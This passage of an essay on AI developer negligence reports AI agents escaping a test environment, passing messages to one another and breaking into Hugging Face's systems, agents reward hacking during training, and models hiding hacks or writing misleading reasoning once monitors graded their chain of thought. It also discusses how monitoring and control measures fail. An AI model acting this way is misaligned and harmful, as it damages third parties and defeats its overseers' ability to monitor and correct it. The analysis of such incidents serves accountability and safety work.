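The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the first run, although one pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

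Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If that policy was in force at the time, the run breached it. Whether it also breached a norm of the field depends on what other developers had agreed.

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta agreed on a warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that a model's chain of thought may be a fragile source of evidence. But the paper recommended only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is much weaker than a ban. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) allowed that grading a model's reasoning step by step might turn out to be the right approach even if it made the model harder to monitor, and called for more research and for standards.

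Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least Anthropic's second such incident. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought but accidentally did so for several models. It discovered this after building a system that scans training runs for the error, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI also presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged its models' monitorability.

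So Google's run breached at most the company's own policy and an emerging norm, not a settled practice. Even if the practice had been settled, the run would not count as an adoption failure, because nobody has linked it to any harm.

A later case could be different. Suppose a developer exposes the chain of thought to the grader while training a model for release, the model learns to hide its plans, and a monitor then misses an agent that is stealing data. Keeping the chain of thought out of the grader's view, and scanning each run to make sure, is an easy precaution to name and check. A developer that deliberately graded the reasoning because it expected a safer model could cite the Frontier Model Forum's reservation and might have a justified departure. That defense would not cover a developer that exposed the reasoning by accident, because it never weighed the risk. OpenAI's scanning system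 would also count against that developer, as a competitor's radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*, if the accuser could show that the monitor failed because the model hid its reasoning.

### Training a model to have the intended aims

Developers would need less monitoring if they could reliably train a model to have the aims they intended, which researchers call alignment. Everyone in the field wants this, but nobody has a method known to achieve it reliably. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

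Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and this changes how the models usually behave. But good behaviour in training and tests doesn't prove that a model has the intended aims. Google's run, for example, shows that a model under pressure to stop cheating can keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

The charge that "the company failed to align its model" therefore fails the first of the six questions, because it describes a result and not an act. It is like accusing a doctor of failing to cure a disease that has no cure. If an agent causes harm because training gave it an aim its developer did not intend, that aim will usually be due to a knowledge gap.

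The developer may still be at fault for specific acts. Engineers may have found that a training task rewarded cheating and left it in, although they could easily have removed it. The company may have seen the agent misbehave in tests and then given it access to a payment system with nobody watching. A developer that cannot correct a model's aims can still limit what the model can reach, and the less confident it is about those aims, the stronger its reasons for doing so. An accuser can put each of these charges through the six questions.

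### How settled each precaution is

The answers below describe the position in December 2026. The last column assumes that the developer had made no specific promise of its own.

| Precaution | Do experts agree on it? | Is it precise enough to check? | Is there proof that it works? | Do most leading developers do it? | Can it support a charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer security and incident response | Yes | Yes, for the established measures | Yes against familiar attacks; uncertain against capable agents | Most promise it, but outsiders can seldom check | Yes, for the established measures |
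| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, on the need to test | For automated tests; much less for agents and human uplift | It can reveal an ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one | Yes | Yes, if there was no test; seldom over the choice of test |
| Audit by outsiders | Yes, on the need for audits | No; risks, access and criteria all vary | Mostly indirect evidence from other fields | Some outside assessment, mostly from public information | Not yet |
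| Monitoring of actions and written reasoning | Yes, on the need to monitor; not on a ban on grading the reasoning | Some measures are | It catches some misbehaviour, and may catch less in newer models | AI monitors are common | Sometimes, for a specific lapse |
| Training for the intended aims | On the goal, not on a method | No | No method is reliable | All try | No; usually a knowledge gap |

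## A worked verdict on the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI had left some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face; they were looking for answers to the test.

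According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The verdict depends mostly on what people at OpenAI knew on particular days.

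| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert inside the research network | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of an internal service, which then failed | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and rebuilt it |
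| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | Set off an alert while attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
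| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

### California's suit and OpenAI's answer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law lists technical precautions. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices.

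He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If he can produce policies that OpenAI broke, they will be good evidence of which precautions the company knew about and thought practical.

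According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An investigator needs to know when each incident happened and when OpenAI found out about it. If OpenAI discovered a spring incident only in August, by searching old records, that incident does not show what the company knew in July.

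Someone can also foresee a harm without knowing how to prevent it. The accuser has to name particular precautions, because "without proper oversight" is too vague to pass the first of the six questions.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI's technical report adds the defence that the agents got out through software flaws nobody had known about.

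The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own security tool raised an alert on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in while it was happening.

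### Which standards count

NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results for any organisation to aim for, in February 2024. These results include giving people and programs only the access they need (least privilege), protecting networks from unauthorised use, watching for suspicious events and containing incidents. In April 2025, NIST revised its incident-response guide to fit the framework. NIST wrote both documents for organisations in general, and neither explains how to confine an AI agent that can hack, so they can support only a charge about ordinary security.

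The key practices that American agencies published in October 2026 fit the case much better, but they came too late to be a standard for judging conduct in July. Some of their advice may also reflect what the field learned from the incident.

OpenAI's own later changes also need to be interpreted carefully. On 20 July it blocked the test and initially cut off outgoing network access for all research workloads in that environment. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists further changes, including more isolated test environments and automated monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.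 It also paused some training of its newest models, which it says was costly.

These changes are useful evidence on the fifth question, feasibility, because they show what OpenAI could do and how fast. They do not prove that OpenAI was careless before. California's rules of evidence do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because allowing it would discourage companies from making repairs.

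### Restricting network access

OpenAI did isolate its tests, in that the agents had no direct connection to the internet. But they could use an internal service that supplied software, and that service was connected to the internet. The missing precaution was closing this indirect route during hacking tests.

Least privilege and network separation were settled practice long before July, and the NIST framework covers both. OpenAI calls them core security fundamentals. It says that some research needed outside software, and that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Even the company that made the service did not know about its flaws.

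That defence is reasonable for the original design but incomplete. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, so it had some reason to expect them to find one in the software around them.

The defence is much weaker after 5 July. By then responders had found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later, with the service still connected. Within a day the agents had found another way through it.

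OpenAI could have closed the route, since it removed the service from this environment altogether later in July. Closing it would probably have worked, too. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, OpenAI's other controls stopped it, and it got out only through the service.

The agents' first escapes, in the spring, were largely due to a knowledge gap, because OpenAI did not know of the flaws or fully understand what its agents could do with them. But leaving the route open after 5 July was an adoption failure.

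OpenAI had also let many test programs share one login to the service, which plainly breached least privilege. The shared login helped the agents take control of the service in June, but OpenAI had withdrawn it before they broke into Hugging Face. It therefore does poorly on the sixth question as an explanation for that break-in.

The defence that the flaws were unknown does not cover everything the agents did, either. On 19 July they took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a flaw that was already public. OpenAI says this was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so it needs a separate verdict, which would depend on how much time OpenAI had to install a fix.

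### Acting on the alerts

When the security tool raised its alert on 27 June, staff could have paused the hacking tests until someone had established what the agents had done and what they could reach. This is a specific precaution, familiar to anyone who handles computer break-ins. Containing incidents is one of the outcomes in the NIST framework. NIST warned in the 2012 edition of its incident-response guide that letting a known break-in continue is dangerous because the attacker may compromise other systems.

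The best excuse for the staff on duty is that a hacking test is expected to set off security alarms, so an alarm alone didn't show that something had gone wrong. The trouble also came from one of OpenAI's own experiments, and the company says such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. A response plan written for outside intruders may not have told staff when to stop a test.

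But the staff had also traced the alarm to agents that were using the internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, which was not part of the test. They could see, without needing a theory of AI behaviour, that the agents were outside their bounds.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. A team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff on duty had seen the messages in June, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or what that meant. Barry Turner found the same pattern in the disasters he studied. Their lack of information does not excuse OpenAI on the second question, because those leaders could easily have found out by asking their colleagues.

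Pausing would have delayed some test results, which was minor compared with the possible harm, and OpenAI showed it could stop the tests quickly once it took the July alert seriously.

It is less certain that a pause in June would have prevented the break-in than a pause in July. The tests that led to the break-in began after the service had failed and OpenAI had rebuilt it. If staff had stopped a single test on 27 June and started another a few days later, the result might have been the same. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests paused after 5 July while it studied the agents' records, the agents could not have broken into Hugging Face on 11 July. An accuser should therefore give more weight to the decision to resume testing on 7 July than to the better-known decision to let a test continue in June.

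OpenAI nearly concedes the point. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day that they "should have". This was an adoption failure. Of the four charges, it is the clearest because it depends least on anything new about AI.

### Monitoring internal tests

OpenAI was monitoring its network, and its security tools produced the alerts in June and July. But OpenAI was not using AI monitors to read these agents' actions and written reasoning as the tests ran.

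No written standard before July required a developer to do that. The NIST framework calls for monitoring computers and networks, which most companies do with ordinary security tools. Researchers had published work on reading a model's reasoning, but the methods were new and their limits were uncertain. A developer that had never built such a monitor could argue that the practice was not yet settled.

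OpenAI cannot easily argue this about itself. It already used such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, so it knew of the precaution, had the resources to run it and had its own experience of how well it worked. It had not used them on tests in which agents with reduced safeguards were trying to hack, where they were probably needed more.

OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring, partly by using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well its July monitors would have done. An alert would also have prevented the break-in only if somebody had acted on it, and the test had continued after the June alert.

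Still, these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Before attacking an outside company, one noted that doing so was arguably unauthorised. Even a fairly crude monitor would have had a good chance of noticing that.

On balance, this was an adoption failure by OpenAI, though a less certain one than the failure to act on alerts. The verdict is based on OpenAI's own earlier practice, so it would not automatically apply to another developer.

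### Training that rewards cheating

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. One task required an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents tried more often to probe and exploit the surrounding systems. Some training tasks were also accidentally impossible, because they needed internet files that the agents weren't allowed to fetch.

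Developers, including OpenAI, which was writing about reward hacking ten years ago, have known about the problem for at least a decade. But "do not reward cheating" is a goal, and neither the NIST framework nor any other security standard of the time explained how to achieve it. OpenAI says it had fixed the great majority of the reward hacks it had seen. It also points out that users sometimes want a clever shortcut, so it can be hard to decide during training which shortcuts to punish.

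The accuser could instead name a narrower precaution, such as removing tasks that agents cannot solve honestly. In the hacking test, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

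(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Removing the unsolved tasks would have been easy and might well have kept many agents from looking for another way to the answers. But without those tasks, the test could not show when a new model first became able to solve one. OpenAI is now training agents to report that a task is broken and stop. If that works, the unsolved tasks could stay in the test.

It is also unclear how much the training contributed. OpenAI writes only that it may have made the research model more inclined to use such techniques. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products made it less likely to attack surrounding systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. So adding those instructions and controls might have prevented much of the harm without retraining, but it would also have made the test a poorer measure of what the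 model could do without safeguards.

Most of this problem was a knowledge gap, but part of it may have been an adoption failure. That would be the case if engineers knew in May or June that a particular task was rewarding agents for breaking out, and left it in. It is unclear whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May knew that training was rewarding such behaviour.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

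Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a separate incident at Britain's AISI. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, or about 8%, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and believed that none had caused real harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the agents to stay within bounds, and nobody was monitoring the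 test live. It has since advised evaluators to allow internet access only where they can justify it, monitor tests live, and design them assuming that a capable model may exceed its task.

If two rival developers and a specialist government institute had similar incidents, an accuser can hardly argue that OpenAI fell below the custom of the field. But a whole field can be too slack, as Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*, so those incidents do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

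They also resemble OpenAI's case less than they first appear to. AISI deliberately left its internet access open, so we can learn little from its incident about how well other organisations closed theirs. Its lack of live monitoring is a closer parallel, and is the best evidence that such monitoring was not yet customary. But AISI noticed the problem a week after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If AISI ran its tests during that week, it had a warning that OpenAI lacked.

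These accounts don't help defend OpenAI's handling of the alerts. To do that, they would have to show that other organisations also found agents moving through their networks and let the tests continue.

| Precaution | Standard before July 2026 | Best point for OpenAI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting network access | NIST framework: least privilege and protection of networks | The flaws were unknown, and direct access was already blocked | Mixed: largely a knowledge gap in the spring, an adoption failure after 5 July |
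| Acting on alerts | NIST framework and incident-response guide: contain the incident | Hacking tests normally set off alarms | Adoption failure |
| Monitoring internal tests | NIST framework for networks; none for reading an AI's reasoning, but OpenAI did so elsewhere | Live monitoring of tests was not yet customary | Adoption failure, less certain |
| Avoiding training that rewards such conduct | None | No reliable method existed | Mostly a knowledge gap; undetermined for particular tasks |

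### The European inquiries

European officials are asking about several of the same precautions. The European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Its AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describing the subjects as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

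The Commission could open formal cases in December, although the decision may slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

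The AI Act's duties for developers already applied in July, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether they cover internal tests. The research model is the hardest case because OpenAI never meant to release it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. If the Act does not apply, the Commission cannot fine OpenAI under it, but that would not make the decision to resume testing on 7 July any more careful. If the Commission finds that OpenAI broke the Act, its decision will affect these verdicts only to the extent that it identifies what OpenAI should have done and when.

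## Whether the charge is premature for frontier AI

The case against OpenAI rested mainly on ordinary security practice and on precautions the company already took elsewhere. A critic could accept that case and still think it too early to make similar charges across a field where experts disagree about so much. Whether it is too early depends on how many of the field's failures are ones people know how to avoid, such as ignoring an alert, and how many come from problems nobody can yet solve.

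### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

In May 2026 more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to use them. This conclusion is more credible because people who meet to plan research have no obvious reason to play down the need for it.

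Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. In the detailed discussion, they claim only that established methods would "likely" have prevented "some" incidents. These methods are better instructions to the model, further training, red teaming and monitoring. The discussion does not show which method was missing in each incident. The incidents include largely automated cyberattacks, a steep rise in fake nude and sexual abuse images, and suicides among vulnerable people who had used chatbots. The Hugging Face attack came two months after the meeting.

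The fake images best support a charge of adoption failure. The participants consider the science here comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and the ease with which people can remove some safeguards. Suppose a commercial service lets a teenager upload a classmate's photograph and receive a nude version. The missing precaution is refusing such requests, which most reputable developers that keep their models' weights private already do. Their example counts against the service, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

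The charge is weaker against a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and nobody can reliably prevent that. Developers can remove the relevant images from the training data, which is harder for users to undo. In an experiment with text about biological hazards, filtering the data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as adding safeguards after the initial training did. A developer that never filtered its data may therefore have skipped a known precaution, even though no complete solution exists yet.

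The suicides are harder to classify. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests did not detect that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Whether that was an adoption failure depends on what developers then knew about testing for such agreeableness. A developer that released a similar model a year later without testing for it would have much less excuse.

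Other weaknesses remain despite everything developers have tried. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. A company's failure to make its model impossible to trick therefore reflects a knowledge gap. The Singapore participants' conclusion supports the charge of adoption failure for particular harms and precautions, which an accuser still has to identify.

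### Whether voluntary standards already count

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, wrote that good safety practice among frontier developers was emerging. They pointed out that American courts generally treat a breach of an industry's safety standards or customs as strong evidence of negligence, so a practice can matter in court before any legislature adopts it.

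One of the hypothetical cases described by Van der Merwe and colleagues resembles what happened two years later. Researchers testing a powerful model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought the company might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. Their example is good evidence that people outside the companies could foresee this kind of accident by May 2024. But "reasonable precautions" doesn't specify what the company should have done, so the example doesn't show that anyone knew how to prevent the accident. They also found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

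Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue more boldly that voluntary standards already have legal force and that many AI companies appear to be in breach of them. Their main example is NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which suggests that developers "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST consulted widely before it published its risk framework, and in 2023 leading companies told the White House that they would develop and adopt shared standards through forums such as that framework. From this, Kierans and colleagues infer that reasonable care includes having a plan to halt, even if most companies lack one.

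The first part of this argument is sound, because a court can treat a voluntary document as evidence of what a careful developer would do. The second part goes too far. NIST told organisations to apply its framework as best suited their needs and resources, not to adopt every suggestion. Kierans and colleagues cite no ruling in which a court applied the framework to an AI developer, and their evidence about company practice dates from 2024. By December 2025 most published frameworks included conditions for halting development, so industry custom has moved towards NIST's suggestion.

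The accuser would also have to show that the missing plan mattered. A plan to halt development would not stop a thief from copying a model's weights from a poorly protected server. OpenAI was able to halt its hacking tests in July, but decided to do so too late.

### Why Choi doubts a professional standard

Bryan Choi, a scholar of law and computer science, gives the best reasons for caution in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He observes that many people say AI developers owe the public special duties but agree on little about what those duties require. He asks whether courts should judge developers as they have traditionally judged doctors. Under that professional standard, which resembles *Bolam*, a jury cannot find the field's customs unreasonable.

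Choi would reserve this deference for work that meets three conditions: the science is uncertain enough that practitioners must rely on judgement, even competent work sometimes ends in serious harm, and society cannot do without the service. Medicine meets all three. Some patients die under good doctors, juries may be too quick to blame the doctor, and people still need doctors.

AI development clearly meets the condition about harm. It partly meets the condition about judgement, because developers choose many settings by trial and error and cannot fully explain why some work better than others. But Choi thinks AI developers have fewer such choices than software engineers do and use fairly similar methods, so they may eventually agree on what is reasonable.

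His main doubt concerns the last condition. In 2024 he did not consider AI essential in the way that medicine is. Prominent people in the field had also warned that AI could threaten human survival, and he asked why courts should let an occupation govern itself when many of its leaders believed it could not. More than a billion people now use generative AI, which weakens his first reason, although many people can use a service without depending on it.

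For now, Choi favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law once applied this rule to aviation, when aircraft were dangerous, hard to control and not yet essential. Strict liability would compensate victims without anyone having to settle how careful developers must be. For the same reason, an investigator could not learn from a finding of liability whether a developer had left out a known precaution. Strict liability is also a limited deterrent, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its resources, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

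### The example of software

Software engineers have tried for decades to agree on a definition of reasonable practice. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) reports that they remain sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. Frontier AI developers may therefore not agree on one soon either.

Part of the difficulty is that software is hard to test. An engineer who loads a steel beam with one ton and then with three can estimate how it will behave under two. A program can work on a million inputs and fail on the next because that input reaches a line of code that the others didn't. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no choices has 2^60 possible paths, or about a billion billion. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

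Choi was more hopeful about AI. A model learns an approximation of a pattern in its data, so developers can hold back some of the data, test the model on it and estimate how well the model will do on new cases. This works if the test cases resemble real use and the model responds to them as it would in real use. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, but much less safe for a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

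Suppose an agent behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. A statistician would normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time, because

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003.

That estimate doesn't measure how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Testing an advanced agent may therefore be more like testing software than Choi expected in 2024.

Choi himself suggests listing the worst practices in AI development, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. In this essay he leans towards judging developers by their customs, partly because courts could still punish conduct that is obviously unacceptable. People who disagree about the best way to build a model can still agree that nobody should leave its weights behind a shared password. A charge of adoption failure needs agreement on one precaution, not a complete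 theory of good AI development.

### Models that their makers doubt they can control

The most serious evidence that existing methods may not be enough comes from inside the leading companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely and that researchers have not found a technical way to control them. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

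Mills does not name these sources, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dispute the problem in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead. Choi's question about self-governance has also become more pressing. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly quoted its chief executive's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

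If these accounts are right, a developer whose monitor fails because the model deceived it may be facing a knowledge gap. Forcing every company to install the same kind of monitor would not close that gap.

A company that cannot control a model can still decline to release it, just as a drug company can decline to sell a medicine it cannot make safe. Withholding a model is a specific, familiar and feasible step, even though it costs revenue, and most published frameworks already include conditions for it. If a company released a model that its own tests showed it could not control, and harm followed, an accuser would have a strong case. Not knowing how to control the model would be a poor defence, because it would be a reason to withhold the model.

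The same argument does not yet apply to a company that keeps training new models. Insiders disagree about whether companies should stop, so stopping is not a settled precaution. Withholding a model also prevents only some kinds of harm. As the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model, for example, drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

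### Who benefits from waiting for agreement

Developers help write the standards others will use to judge them, which gives some of them a reason to delay. Sustained opposition can prevent consensus, so a company could object to an expensive test for years and then, after an accident, argue that the field had never agreed on it. Independent experts may not be able to correct this. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

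Companies can also benefit from keeping poor records. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence claims may discourage a developer from investigating or documenting its models' risks, because a plaintiff could use the documents against it. They suggest that legislators could require such investigations, or count them as evidence that the developer took care.

Many objections from developers are honest, and developers often know more about their models than anyone else on the committee. An investigator should therefore read their reasons to see whether they concern how well the precaution works ("This test gives misleading results") or its cost ("This test would delay our release"). It also helps to look at what the company does elsewhere, as with OpenAI's use of monitors.

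If nobody writes a standard, that may be a standard-setting failure. But anyone who makes that charge has to name a body that was responsible for writing one, as the Board of Trade was for lifeboat rules. That is difficult in the United States, where NIST's guidance is voluntary and no federal agency has a comparable duty to set rules for frontier models. It is easier in the European Union, where the Commission can request harmonised standards under the AI Act.

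Anyone who calls a missing standard a failure must also show that people knew enough to write it. A regulator could already require developers to screen their training data for images of child sexual abuse, or to record every time an agent leaves its test environment, so the lack of such rules could be a standard-setting failure. But nobody has a reliable method of giving a model the intended aims, so the lack of a rule prescribing one reflects a knowledge gap.

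A developer that knew of the precaution is not excused because no rule required it. But a badly designed rule could excuse too much, for example if legislators gave immunity from lawsuits to every company that follows an approved standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this immunity would give companies less reason to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practice while the field is still learning.

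### Licensing AI engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession. Licensing would help most with the fourth of the six questions, whether the precaution applied to this actor, as Missouri's licensing law did in the Hyatt case. If OpenAI had needed a licensed engineer's signature before resuming its hacking tests on 7 July, an investigator would know whom to ask about that decision. Before signing, the engineer might also have asked what the agents had been doing.

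Choi sees practical difficulties in licensing AI developers. This would reduce the number of people allowed to do the work while countries are competing in AI, although legislators could limit the reduction by licensing those who already do it. Licensed developers would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when he wrote his essay. He also doubts that a professional standard of care requires licensing, since courts began applying that standard to doctors when medical education was still unsettled.

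It is also unclear what the licensing examination would cover. Examiners could ask how to restrict an agent's access to a network or keep practice questions out of a final test, but they could not ask for a dependable way to align a model. The public might still assume that a licensed engineer knew one. If courts deferred to the profession's customs, engineers who mostly work for a few companies would largely decide what counted as careful conduct.

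A licence does not guarantee careful work, either. Both of the Hyatt engineers had one.

### The costs of the two mistakes

An investigator can mistake a knowledge gap for an adoption failure, or the reverse. The first mistake leads to enforcing measures that don't work. Companies spend money on them and may take more risks because they feel protected. The penalty in Google's training run could have misled people in this way. Blaming engineers for a problem nobody could have solved also gives them a reason to hide the next one.

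Calling an adoption failure a knowledge gap leaves a working precaution unused while researchers look for another. The Singapore participants cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in one year. More research on detection would not make a commercial service refuse requests that its competitors already refuse. Excusing neglect as ignorance also rewards people for not finding out. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

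Which mistake is worse depends on the precaution. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that every developer must install a new kind of monitor. The rule would cost the industry $10 million a year and, if the monitor works, would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If *p* is the probability that it works, the rule is worthwhile when

100*p* > 10,

or when *p* is above 10%. Now suppose that a monitor that doesn't work would make companies overconfident, so that they gave their agents more access and caused an extra $40 million of harm. The rule is then worthwhile only when

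100*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 10,

which requires *p* to be above about 36%. These figures are invented, but they show why false confidence can matter more than the price of the equipment. Pausing a test after an alert carries little of this danger. It costs some time, and staff can restart the test if the alarm proves false.

This calculation helps a regulator decide what to require next, but it doesn't help an investigator establish what people knew last year. A 40% chance that the monitor works would justify requiring it from January 2027, because the possible harm is so large. But a company that lacked the monitor in 2026 would not have failed to adopt a precaution known to work, because at the time the monitor was more likely to fail than to work.
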